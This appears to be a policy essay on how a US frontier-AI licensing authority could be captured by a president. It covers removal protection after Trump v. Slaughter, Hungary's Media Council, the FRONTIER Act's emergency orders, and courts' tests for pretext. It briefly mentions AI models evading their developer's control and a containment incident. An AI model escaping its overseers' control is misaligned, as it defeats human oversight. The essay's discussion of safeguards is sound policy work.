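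ABC's stations filed their applications under protest on 28 May. By the end of July, the FCC had received over 140,000 comments from local communities supporting the stations, according to *ABC Calls on FCC to Dismiss Early Renewal License Review* (Patton, 2026). Carr called the campaign a standard public relations strategy and promised to follow "the facts and the law", according to *FCC chair says all options remain on table in ABC license review* (Shepardson, 2026).

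Disney and ABC sued the FCC in August, alleging "a retaliatory campaign" (CBS News, *Disney and ABC sue FCC over early license renewals*, 2026). Carr answered that they were in the wrong court at the wrong time, because the FCC had not yet decided anything about the licences (Hearn, *Disney Is Fighting FCC ‘At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court’*, 2026). This is a natural defence for an agency that punishes companies by reviewing them. At an October hearing, ABC's lawyer replied that the company had to wait with its "head on a guillotine" (CBS News, *ABC asks federal judge to block FCC's early license review*, 2026).

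On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the FCC's early review of ABC's licenses, writing, "This is not a close case." She found that ABC would probably prove the FCC had retaliated against it for protected speech. But she refused a broader order against informal threats because ABC had not specified what the threats might be (Kunzelman and Bedayn, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*). The FCC said that the injunction was wrong on the facts and the law, and that it expected to win the case eventually.

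Gomez called the FCC a "paper tiger" after the ruling and urged other broadcasters to fight. But Paramount and Nexstar had good reason not to, because each wanted the commission to approve a deal that even a successful lawsuit could have delayed. ABC had years left on its licences, so it could keep broadcasting while it sued. A developer with an unreleased model would be closer to Paramount's position than ABC's.

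The statute gave commissioners no removal protection under Nixon either, so a change in the law can't explain why the FCC behaved differently under Trump. The chairman and the president had changed how they saw the agency. Carr has said that he works under a president who can dismiss him, and a chairman who agrees with the president doesn't need to fear dismissal anyway.

### The end of removal protection

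For 90 years, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) allowed Congress to protect commissioners from dismissal. William Humphrey was a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. President Franklin Roosevelt fired Humphrey in 1933 for opposing the administration's policies, although the law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". After Humphrey died, his executor pursued the claim for his pay. The Court unanimously ruled for the estate because it considered the FTC's work closer to a legislature's or a court's than to the president's.

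Trump challenged this arrangement soon after returning to office. Executive Order 14215, of 18 February 2025, required independent agencies to send their important draft rules to the White House for review. It let the White House budget director adjust how they spent their money, which weakens the protection of a separate budget. It also barred their employees from adopting legal interpretations that contradicted the president's or the attorney general's. The order exempted the Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy. A similar order covering an AI authority could let the president decide what "catastrophic risk" meant in every licensing decision, unless a court disagreed.

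A month later Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who exercises that power must answer to the president, who must be able to dismiss them. The court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

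Besides his argument from constitutional history, Roberts argued that independent agencies had never been free of politics, and that insulating them from the president mostly made them more obedient to Congress. If the president controls every agency, voters know whom to blame. Hegseth made the same democratic argument against letting Anthropic decide how the army may use AI. The argument is weaker when the president is an aspiring autocrat, who may use the agencies to stop voters from hearing criticism or having a fair choice at the next election.

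Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent argued that Congress and presidents had long agreed to keep some decisions away from party politics, so that they wouldn't depend on who was "disfavored or owed a favor". Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, shared some of this concern. He pointed out that Congress had given the agencies enormous powers assuming that the president wouldn't control them, but the president now did. A company out of favour might survive an FCC investigation, he wrote, then face a new FTC rule against one of its long-standing practices and a case before another agency.

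Gorsuch also doubted that Congress could easily correct this. Congress can grant a power by a simple majority, but a president will probably veto a law that takes the power back, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber. So if lawmakers create an AI authority under a president they trust, a later president will probably keep it.

The ruling concerns only the FTC, but the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The dissenters listed several of them, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (DLA Piper, 2026). That commission is probably the closest American model for an authority that licenses a dangerous technology. Trump had already dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

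### The exception for the Federal Reserve

The same day, the court protected one agency, the Federal Reserve. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, in August 2025 over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. In *Trump v. Cook*, the justices ruled five to four that she could stay while she challenged the dismissal, because the president had not given her proper notice or a hearing. They also held that Congress may protect the Fed's governors from dismissal without cause.

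The court based this on history. The first Congress created a national bank whose directors answered to private shareholders, and the majority saw the Federal Reserve as that bank's descendant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings.

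Congress can't count on protecting a strong AI regulator by modeling it on the Federal Reserve, even though both deal with risks to the whole economy. The Fed's exception depends on its historical lineage rather than its importance, and no institution of the 1790s licensed anything much like a frontier model. A future court could reason differently, as the current one did about *Humphrey's Executor*.

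The *Cook* case also shows how removal protection works when it is available. The president needed a reason to remove Cook, so he made an accusation against her, and the court did not decide whether it was true. Cook could dispute it while keeping her job, whereas Slaughter remained out of office while her case went through the courts. A protected AI regulator would have the same advantage as Cook, though a president could still search the regulator's past for an excuse.

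### What Congress could still do for an AI authority

A US authority that wrote binding rules for developers, decided their license applications and punished violations would almost certainly exercise executive power, so the president could fire its leaders at will. Congress could still protect the authority in some other ways.

The law could require more than a bare majority for a decision. Suppose an authority has five members, at most three from one party, and needs four votes to refuse a licence. The president's party can't refuse a critic's application on its own. Dismissing the other party's members doesn't change this if the law requires four votes rather than four-fifths of the members present, because only three members remain.

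The rule would be useless if the authority could get the same result by doing nothing. If a developer has to wait for approval, the president can dismiss enough members to prevent any vote. Trump's dismissal of Gwynne Wilcox left the National Labor Relations Board without enough members to decide cases for most of 2025. A labour board that can't act mainly harms workers with complaints, but an AI authority that couldn't act would block every new model. That would include models made by the president's friends, which might discourage a president from using this method for long. The Congressional Research Service notes that requirements of this kind can make an agency slow or unable to act, which would be a serious problem when a model was dangerous.

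Congress could also separate testing from licensing. The majority in *Slaughter* distinguished executive power from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress do its work. A body that tested models and published its findings, without deciding anything, might therefore still have members whom the president couldn't dismiss at will. It couldn't stop an official from unfairly refusing a licence, but if it had publicly found the model safe, the official would have to explain the refusal. The body would need access to unreleased models, which a developer might not provide unless the law required it.

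Two other possibilities are less certain. The court left open whether the president can directly dismiss "inferior officers", who work under a superior and can be appointed by a department head or a court. In 1838 Congress had federal judges appoint steamboat inspectors, so it might try something similar for AI inspectors. The court also didn't decide whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised tribunals, such as the Tax Court, from dismissal. Neither route would help much if the inspectors or judges only advised an official the president controlled.

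The examiners who do the tests also need protection from dismissal. Civil-service law makes it hard to dismiss ordinary employees, but its protections don't cover certain jobs that influence policy. In 2026 the government moved tens of thousands more positions into that category, including some at independent agencies, as Gorsuch pointed out. If examiners at an AI authority held such positions, a president might be able to replace the person who wrote an inconvenient safety report without removing the authority's leaders.

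These limits come from the US Constitution. Many other countries give their regulators strong protection from removal, but it doesn't always protect the right people.

### How Hungary's Media Council protected loyalists

On paper, Hungary's Media Council was far more independent than the FCC. Under the law that Orbán's party, Fidesz, passed in 2010, the council's five members served for nine years, more than two parliamentary terms, and the government couldn't simply dismiss them. Parliament elected them by a two-thirds vote, which in most countries would force the governing party to agree on candidates with the opposition.

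The parties were supposed to nominate council members together, but if they couldn't agree, a two-thirds vote of the nominating committee was enough. Votes on the committee were weighted by each party's seats in parliament, and Fidesz had two-thirds of the seats, so it didn't need any other party's agreement. It filled every place on the council in 2010 and again in 2019. The council that refused to renew Klubrádió's licence met several of the usual tests of legal independence, even though Fidesz had chosen all its members.

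Long terms also allowed Fidesz to prepare for losing power. Mónika Karas, the council's chair, resigned in October 2021, about a year before her term ended and six months before an election that the opposition had some hope of winning. Her early departure let the Fidesz government choose her successor, András Koltay, for a term that would have lasted until 2030. If Orbán had lost in April 2022, the new government would have faced a hostile media regulator beyond the end of its first term.

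Orbán won that election, but Koltay did not serve out his nine-year term, which would have run until 2030. After Orbán's defeat in 2026, Gábor Polyák, a media-law scholar who had long criticised the council, became its chair. The council's independence will depend on whether he and his colleagues can also rule against the new government.

A parliament with enough votes can always end a term early by changing the law, and Orbán's parliament had done so. Hungary's data protection commissioner, András Jóri, had a six-year term due to end in 2014, but at the beginning of 2012 parliament replaced his office with a new authority under a different head. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this violated the independence that EU law requires, but Jóri never got his job back.

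Long terms and removal protection favour whoever makes the appointments. The rules that protect a good regulator from a bad president can also keep a captured regulator in office under a good one. An aspiring autocrat who expected to lose an election could fill an AI authority with loyalists, who might then delay approval of models from companies that had supported the winner. In the United States, the *Slaughter* ruling would at least allow the next president to dismiss them on the first day.

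Even the original court case on removal protection, Humphrey's Executor, involved a political appointee. According to Gorsuch, Humphrey seems to have got his FTC job mainly through loyalty to the Republican Party, and he had close connections with timber companies that the FTC had investigated. The rule named after him protected commissioners whether or not they were impartial experts.

### Does legal independence lead to independence in practice?

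The FCC and the Media Council are only two agencies, both well known because of accusations of political abuse. In *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013), the political scientists Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop compared regulators' legal independence with their independence in practice across many countries. They found that the law made a significant difference, and that agencies with more legal protection tended to be more independent in practice. So did agencies in countries with a stronger rule of law, or with more political actors able to block a change of policy.

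Martino Maggetti found a less clear connection when he compared a smaller group of West European regulators in *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007). He concluded that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. The two results are compatible, because legal independence can help on average and still fail in particular countries.

Independence in practice is also hard to measure. Researchers often look at how long agency heads stay in office and whether they leave when the government changes. An early departure can be a sign of political pressure, but a long tenure doesn't show independence, because a loyal regulator has no reason to leave and the leader has no reason to dismiss one. By this measure, Hungary's Media Council under Fidesz could look quite independent for most of its existence, and Carr would look secure too.

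Hanretty and Koop's findings suggest that legal protection is worth having, particularly before an aspiring autocrat arrives. They also suggest that it will work least well against the leader an AI authority most needs to resist, one who weakens the courts and removes other politicians' power to block decisions. Strong courts and politicians with that power are two of the conditions associated with independence in practice. An average across many ordinary governments may therefore overestimate how well the same law would work against such a leader.

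### An under secretary in the Commerce Department

The bills before Congress don't use the commission design. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It gives most of its powers to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The only provision for choosing this person is a line in the definitions, "who shall be appointed by the Secretary". Unlike the Department of Commerce's other under secretaries, this one wouldn't need the Senate's approval, and the bill sets no fixed term or qualifications.

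The under secretary would write the minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, receive their incident reports, and license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that would assess the largest developers' safety measures. A separate section would let the secretary of commerce suspend a dangerous model in an emergency, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. The president can dismiss the secretary at will, so a president who wanted to change the under secretary's decision would need only one person to comply.

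The bill does much more to prevent capture by industry than capture by the president. An IVO must disclose its funding and prove its independence from the AI industry, and it loses its licence if a material change compromises that independence. The conditions for getting and keeping a licence don't mention independence from the president. An under secretary who wanted to help the White House could favour verifiers that understood what it wanted. The bill allows panels of outside experts to advise on granting and revoking IVO licences, but the under secretary makes the decisions.

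There are good arguments for putting the regulator in the Commerce Department. The department already has some expertise in testing AI models, and one official can react to a dangerous model faster than five commissioners can. The administration would also be clearly responsible for the result. After *Slaughter*, a commission would have lost its strongest legal advantage over a department, since the president could dismiss the leaders of either.

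A commission would still be somewhat harder for a president to capture. The Senate would have to confirm several people, and a party-balance rule would probably give at least one opponent of the president a seat and access to the files. Gomez couldn't stop the Paramount conditions or the review of ABC's licences, but she could vote against the conditions and publicly attack the review from inside the agency. Trump had not dismissed her by late November 2026, although Carr had said that Trump could. By contrast, if the under secretary treated a critic unfairly, the only people in the government who knew might be the under secretary's own subordinates and superiors.

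Congress could improve the bill considerably without creating a commission. It could require Senate confirmation and set qualifications for the under secretary, neither of which *Slaughter* prevents. It could also give the office its own money. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for three years for the department's existing AI centre. Removal protection would be riskier. An official whom the secretary appoints would have to be an inferior officer, and the Supreme Court has sometimes allowed Congress to protect such officers. But it has described that exception as covering officers with limited duties and no policymaking power, and this under secretary would write rules for the whole frontier AI industry.

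## Which rules on licensing decisions leave the least room for abuse?

Even if Congress can't protect the head of an AI authority from dismissal, it can limit what that person may decide, on what grounds and for how long. An official loyal to the president may break these limits, but a company's lawyers can prove a missed deadline or the lack of a required finding much more easily than they can prove the official's motives.

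### What officials may take into account

A closed list of dangers protects against a leader who would stretch a term such as "autonomy risk". The version of Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act that the House of Representatives received in July 2026 has a fairly strict one. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also fit one of three descriptions:

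- The model gives help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or its user.

A chatbot's opinion of the president's tariffs can't meet this definition. Stock market losses don't count as property damage, so officials couldn't restrict a model for frightening investors.

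The definition still leaves some room for abuse. If a military model refused an unlawful order, an official could say that it had evaded its user's control and that the refusal might lead to more than 50 deaths in a battle. The bill also requires an "imminent" catastrophic risk for an emergency order, but defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, that includes a risk that exists today even if the disaster itself is years away. A court might prefer the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but Congress could settle the question by requiring that the harm be likely within a fixed number of days.

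Measurable thresholds stop officials from choosing which companies to regulate. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The under secretary can raise these limits but not lower them, and a change takes at least 180 days to apply. Officials therefore can't suddenly start regulating a small company that criticizes them. They could raise a limit to just above a friendly company's size, but this would also exempt every smaller company.

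Officials can abuse even a clear list by applying it only to critics. In its framework of June 2026, Anthropic suggests an equal-treatment rule that would hold all models with equivalent capabilities to the same standards. No developer could gain or lose on grounds unrelated to its model's evaluation record or dangerous capabilities. That month, Anthropic argued that other public models, including one of OpenAI's, could find the same software flaws as its own. Under the rule, officials would have had to rebut this, restrict the other models too, or leave Anthropic's alone. The rule would help least when a model has a new ability, because the model would have no equivalents, and these are the models officials most want to stop.

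An official with a good reason to restrict a model could still demand something unrelated in exchange for lifting the restriction, such as kinder answers about the president. Congress could require every condition to reduce a listed danger, and ban conditions on what a model says about politicians, parties or public policy. It would also have to stop officials from accepting voluntary promises on these subjects. Skydance volunteered its ombudsman to the FCC, so a ban on imposing conditions would not have covered that offer.

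None of these rules would stop a favour that nobody writes down. An employee could expose one, but *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, points out that the FRONTIER Act has no protection for whistleblowers, although the earlier Great American AI Act did. The bill lets members of the public report incidents confidentially, but the reports go to the under secretary, so this wouldn't help someone whose complaint was about the under secretary.

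### Deadlines, evidence and expiry

If companies need approval before a release, the most useful rule is a deadline after which an unanswered application is automatically approved. An official who wants to stop a model then has to sign a refusal, which the company can challenge.

The deadline works only if officials can't keep restarting it. Suppose they have 30 days to decide, and the count starts over whenever they ask for more information. If they ask on the 29th day three times in a row, the review can take 117 days even if the company always answers immediately. A law could prevent this by requiring officials to ask all their questions in the first ten days, with one short extension if the answers reveal a real problem.

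An AI law can also limit abuse by making restrictions expire automatically, so that a model returns to the market unless an official acts to keep it off. With RCTV and ABS-CBN, the broadcasters' permission to operate expired instead, which helped the governments close them.

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is weak. If the government has to prove the danger, an official without evidence should lose, at least before an impartial judge.

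If the licensing authority has to publish written reasons for its decisions, outsiders can check the evidence and compare how it treats different companies. Officials will also find it harder to change their reasons later. If the government cites a jailbreak in June and the company fixes it, the government will have trouble claiming in August that the real problem was something else.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

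The FRONTIER Act combines several of these rules. It doesn't require approval before a release, so officials can't block a model by ignoring an application. To block a model, the secretary of commerce has to issue an emergency order, which can stop a company from developing the model, releasing it or using it internally.

The secretary starts with a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. Issuing the order requires only a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary normally has to warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger is too urgent to wait. The order lasts at most 45 days.

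The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. The secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. These rights are useful, but the bill doesn't define "adequate evidence" and lets the secretary choose the hearing officer.

To keep the model restricted for longer, the secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. A final order lasts 90 days and needs a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a fresh finding based on the facts at the time. The bill doesn't limit the number of renewals.

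Every order must include the criteria for lifting it. The secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those criteria or the imminent risk is over, and has 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift it. Four congressional committees receive a copy of each order, with the reasons, within three days. They can ask questions and hold hearings, but the emergency section doesn't let them cancel an order.

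A dishonest secretary could exploit several gaps in this procedure. The bill requires the secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so the public might see no official reasons for a restriction during its first 45 days. A final order requires a technical assessment only if the department has published methods for making one, so a secretary who never published any methods could restrict a model without an assessment.

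An order can also apply to "particular persons or categories of persons". A secretary could use this to let hospitals and banks keep using a model while its developer repaired the safeguards, but a dishonest secretary could use it to let only the government's friends keep using the model.

The order also covers any later model trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, unless the secretary says otherwise. This stops a developer from evading the order by relabelling a dangerous model. But companies often use one model to help train the next, so an order against one release could also delay its successor.

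Trahan announced a revised version on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The revised bill would no longer override stronger state laws, Hashim and colleagues report, and it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte hasn't formally joined it. The day counts in the example below come from the July text, so they may change.

### The June restriction under these rules

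Suppose the July bill had already been law on 12 June 2026, and the secretary had used an emergency order instead of export controls to take Anthropic's two models off the market.

The secretary would first have to decide whether the danger met the definition. The model might well help someone cause $1 billion of damage, but only if the reported jailbreak really let attackers use it to break into important computer systems. A preliminary determination would be enough to start, and the bill sets no minimum time for a company to comply. The secretary could therefore still give Anthropic 90 minutes to take down its models, as officials did in June.

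The table compares an honest secretary with one who wants to punish the developer. It assumes the developer repairs its safeguards within five days and asks for a hearing on the last possible day.

| Day | Date | Honest secretary | Secretary acting in bad faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 June 2026 | Issues a provisional order without notice and explains the urgency in writing | Does the same |
| 3 | 15 June | Has sent the order to Congress | Has sent the order to Congress |
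| 5 | 17 June | Receives the developer's request to lift the order | Receives the same request |
| 10 | 22 June | Receives the request for a hearing | Receives the same request |
| 19 | 1 July | Finds that the repair works and lifts the order | Calls the repair inadequate and refuses |
| 40 | 22 July | | Decides the hearing in the government's favour |
| 44 | 26 July | | Issues a final order one day before the provisional order lapses |
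| 134 | 24 October | | Has renewed the final order for 90 days |
| 224 | 22 January 2027 | | Has renewed it again |

If the secretary is honest and the repair succeeds, the models return within 19 days. If the repair doesn't satisfy the secretary but the developer wins its hearing, the order ends by the 45th day. Six weeks is still a long time for a company that turns out to be right, but the company knows from the start when the restriction will end and what it has to do.

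A dishonest secretary can keep the models off the market for 134 days before the first renewal takes effect, unless a court intervenes. Each renewal adds up to 90 days, so two renewals bring the total to as many as 314 days and three to as many as 404, which is probably longer than the models would have stayed competitive. The company could bring the final order forward by about a week by asking for its hearing on the first day, which would mainly help it get to court sooner.

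Even without a renewal, this punishment would cost a company that expected to earn $400 million a week about $7.7 billion over 134 days. If refusing the president a favour raised the chance of such treatment by five percentage points, the company's expected loss from refusing would be about $383 million, almost twice the $200 million from the ten-week ban in the earlier example. But the secretary would have to put false findings in writing and send them to Congress, so companies might find the threat less believable than a sudden export order.

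A more careful secretary might never issue a final order. The bill forbids a second provisional order against the same activity on the same facts, but allows one if the facts are "materially different". People keep finding new jailbreaks, so the secretary could let the first order lapse and base another on the next jailbreak. Eight 45-day orders would cover 360 days. The bill also bars courts from reviewing a provisional order before there is a final one, except for certain constitutional claims. The developer could lose most of a year without getting an ordinary court to examine the evidence.

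Eight orders in a row would look ridiculous, and each would reach four committees of Congress within three days, so a secretary would probably try this only if the president's party controlled both chambers. But two well-timed orders could ruin a model's most profitable months and would look much more like ordinary caution. Congress could close this gap by capping the total days in a year that provisional orders can restrict one developer, or by letting courts review the second order immediately.

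The procedure would still improve on June's export controls, which rested on spoken evidence, according to the Cato Institute. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to describe the danger, say what would end the restriction, and disclose the evidence to the company if it asked for a hearing. An honest secretary could use those documents to answer accusations of favouritism, and a court could examine them if a secretary lied.

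### What a president could still do under other laws

The FRONTIER Act makes its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials couldn't instead use export controls or any other law that doesn't expressly refer to the emergency section. An action that broke this rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. The clause seems intended to prevent a repeat of what happened in June.

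However, the clause restricts officials who say they fear a catastrophe more than those who give a different reason for acting. An official who says that a model could help hackers destroy a power grid has to use the emergency procedure, but one who says that a rival country shouldn't have such advanced technology may still be able to use export controls, with no 45-day limit and no hearing.

The clause covers actions taken "in whole or in substantial part" because of catastrophic risk, so a developer could argue that the government's stated reason was false. The developer would then be in the odd position of arguing that the government thought its product was dangerous, while the government denied it. If the real reason was political revenge, the clause wouldn't apply, although the First Amendment might.

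The government would keep its other ways to pressure AI companies, such as competition cases and the Pentagon's supply chain designations. The FRONTIER Act also adds a smaller power, which lets the under secretary "at any time" make a very large developer pay for an extra safety assessment. The bill doesn't limit how often this can happen. An assessment doesn't stop a release, but it takes up employees' time and gives outsiders another look at the company's secrets.

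Informal requests are harder to classify. The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model's release, so it might cover a request like the one OpenAI received in June. But a company that has agreed to a request, perhaps to stay on good terms with officials, is unlikely to sue over it.

Congress could write a stronger clause that barred anyone in the government from stopping or delaying the release of a frontier model, whatever their reason, except through the statute's own procedure. The clause would probably need exceptions, for example to enforce sanctions against particular countries, and a determined president would look for ways to exploit them.

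### How the other proposals compare

The main alternatives give officials very different amounts of power over a release.

| Proposal | What happens before release | Who can stop a model | Easiest way to abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The developer publishes a safety report but needs no approval | The secretary of commerce, by emergency order | Repeated emergency orders |
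| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators test the model against federal standards | The secretary of commerce | Standards or growth limits that hurt one company |
| MONITOR Act | The developer needs approval | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Delay |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer publishes test results | An agency, possibly only by suing | Rejecting an evaluator as unqualified |
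| OpenAI's blueprint | The government must evaluate the model by a deadline | Nobody, under the evaluation rules | Older powers that the blueprint leaves in place |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight. These powers could stop a company from handing all its research to AI, a danger the FRONTIER Act doesn't list. But a captured CAISI could use a growth limit to hold back one developer while its competitors caught up.

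The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a bill that would provide due process and "targeted emergency authority" against models that pose a serious and immediate danger. But the timing is a problem, because the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most of the bill wouldn't take effect for 18 months. Until then, the secretary could halt a model before there were standards that might show whether the decision was fair.

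Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe its licensing system as a formal version of the Trump administration's present approach. Putting the rules in statute would help companies know what the government expected. But of the three bills, only this one would let an official keep a new model off the market just by leaving its application undecided, so it most needs a strict deadline.

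Anthropic's framework would give its agency much less discretion. One of its options forbids the agency to act on its own assessment of a model's risk. The agency could step in only if a developer had failed to publish a required report, had used an unsuitable evaluator, or had given the evaluator too little time or access, or if the developer's or the independent assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The weak point is the evaluator's suitability, which one version would let the agency judge case by case. A hostile agency could then reject whichever evaluator had cleared a critic's model. Congress could prevent this by making the agency approve evaluators before anyone knew their conclusions.

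OpenAI's blueprint, published on 2 June 2026, would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release but wouldn't let it block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. A president who controlled CAISI could perhaps embarrass a company with an unfair report but couldn't use the evaluation to stop its model.

The blueprint gains this advantage by leaving the final decision to the companies, which suits OpenAI. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. She also warns that the strength of the evaluation requirement would depend on CAISI's capacity. If CAISI had too few staff to finish evaluations on time, developers could release models that the government hadn't properly tested. The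 main deterrent would then be the threat of lawsuits after a disaster, and the blueprint doesn't explain how liability would work.

### The cost of tight rules

Rules that make it hard for a government to block a critic's model also protect dangerous models. Anthropic faced this objection in October, when Politico published a draft bill the company had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

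In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it even harder to prevent a dangerous release legally. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that other safety advocates were also angry and that Anthropic promised to revise the draft. Anthropic had a clear interest in limiting a power that the government had just used against it. Its critics mostly feared a reckless company, but a law that addressed only that fear could leave companies exposed to a vindictive president.

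The FRONTIER Act's definition also has gaps that could hinder an honest secretary. It counts only harm from a single incident, so if criminals used a model for 1,000 separate attacks that each did $10 million of damage, none would come near the $1 billion threshold, even though the total would be $10 billion. Officials could try to treat the attacks as one incident, but a court might disagree. And if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover them, because the under secretary can't lower the computation threshold.

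Events can quickly make a list of risks look incomplete. In August, a month after the House of Representatives received the bill, one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, asked to add language on containing AI models. He was responding to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill already covers a model that evades its developer's control, so it offered some protection against this kind of danger.

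One alternative is a duty of care, a general duty to act carefully. Senate negotiators wanted to impose one on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A broad duty can cover a danger that nobody predicted, and it works fairly well when a court applies it after an accident and can examine what went wrong. But a hostile official could use it to argue for blocking almost any model in advance.

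Congress could reduce the conflict by allowing broad powers for a short time and only narrow ones for longer. For example, a secretary might be able to halt a model for 14 days over any serious danger to public safety, but need much stronger evidence of a danger listed in the law to extend the halt. The government could then respond quickly to a new threat, and a false alarm would halt the model for two weeks instead of four months. The law would also have to limit how often the secretary could use the short order. Otherwise, a president could use it again at every release.

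A fourteen-day order might be too short for a real and new danger. Testers could still be trying to understand the danger when the order expired, and Congress would have to add it to the list within days or let the model return. A legislature that distrusts its president may accept that risk, though the risk would fall on everyone the model could harm.

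## Could courts stop a politically motivated decision in time?

Limits on a licensing authority protect a company only if someone, usually a judge, can enforce them. An official who punishes a critic will nearly always cite safety, and sometimes the safety problem will be real. The judge therefore has to determine the actual reason for the decision, preferably before the model is out of date.

### How judges detect a pretext

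In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the US secretary of commerce, decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. Ross said the Justice Department needed the answers to protect minority voters. Government experts expected the question to deter many immigrants from responding and leave about 6.5 million people uncounted, according to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*. The evidence showed that Ross had wanted the question long before the Justice Department requested it, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to make the request.

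In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected Ross's explanation as contrived. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that agencies must give "genuine justifications for important decisions", since judicial review would otherwise be an "empty ritual" (The Texas Tribune, *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold*, 2019).

It was enough for the justices that Ross's stated reason didn't fit the evidence, so they didn't have to establish his real motive. An AI developer could use the same argument if officials had decided, before anyone finished testing its model, to hold it up. But judges normally see only the file the agency gives them, which probably won't include a threat an official made by phone. They look further only if there are strong signs of bad faith.

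Justice Samuel Alito thought judges should not ask whether Ross's stated reasons were "his real reasons". Other dissenters feared that companies and campaigners would start accusing officials of pretext in many kinds of cases, according to Ballotpedia's *Department of Commerce v. New York*. This worry is reasonable for AI safety, because most senior officials have political opinions, and the developer of a dangerous model could search their emails for insults and ask a judge to let the model be released.

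A second test covers officials who threaten one company to hurt another. In 2018 Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, was investigating insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered its members. Some of it was illegal because it covered intentional crimes. The NRA claimed that Vullo told Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, that she would be less interested in its other violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The chairman of Lockton, which administered the policies, privately told the NRA that his company was cutting ties to avoid losing its licence.

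In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that these claims, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group as harshly as they like, but they may not try to suppress its speech through conduct that a company would reasonably understand as a threat. Judges consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the company, how the company reacted, and whether the official mentioned consequences. An offer to overlook a violation can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute one, and it was no defence that some of the insurance was illegal.

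This test fits the quiet favours that a captured AI authority might request. An official who offered a developer a faster review if it stopped serving an opposition newspaper would be doing much the same thing as Vullo allegedly did. But the newspaper would have to find out about the offer, and it might not get a warning like Lockton's phone call to the NRA.

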